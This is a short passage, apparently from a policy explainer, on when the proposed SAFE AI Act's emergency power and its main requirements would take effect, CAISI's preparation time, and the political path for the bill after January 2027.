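The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, its main requirements would have started in mid-2028. The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards, and new models would go through the informal system until then. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
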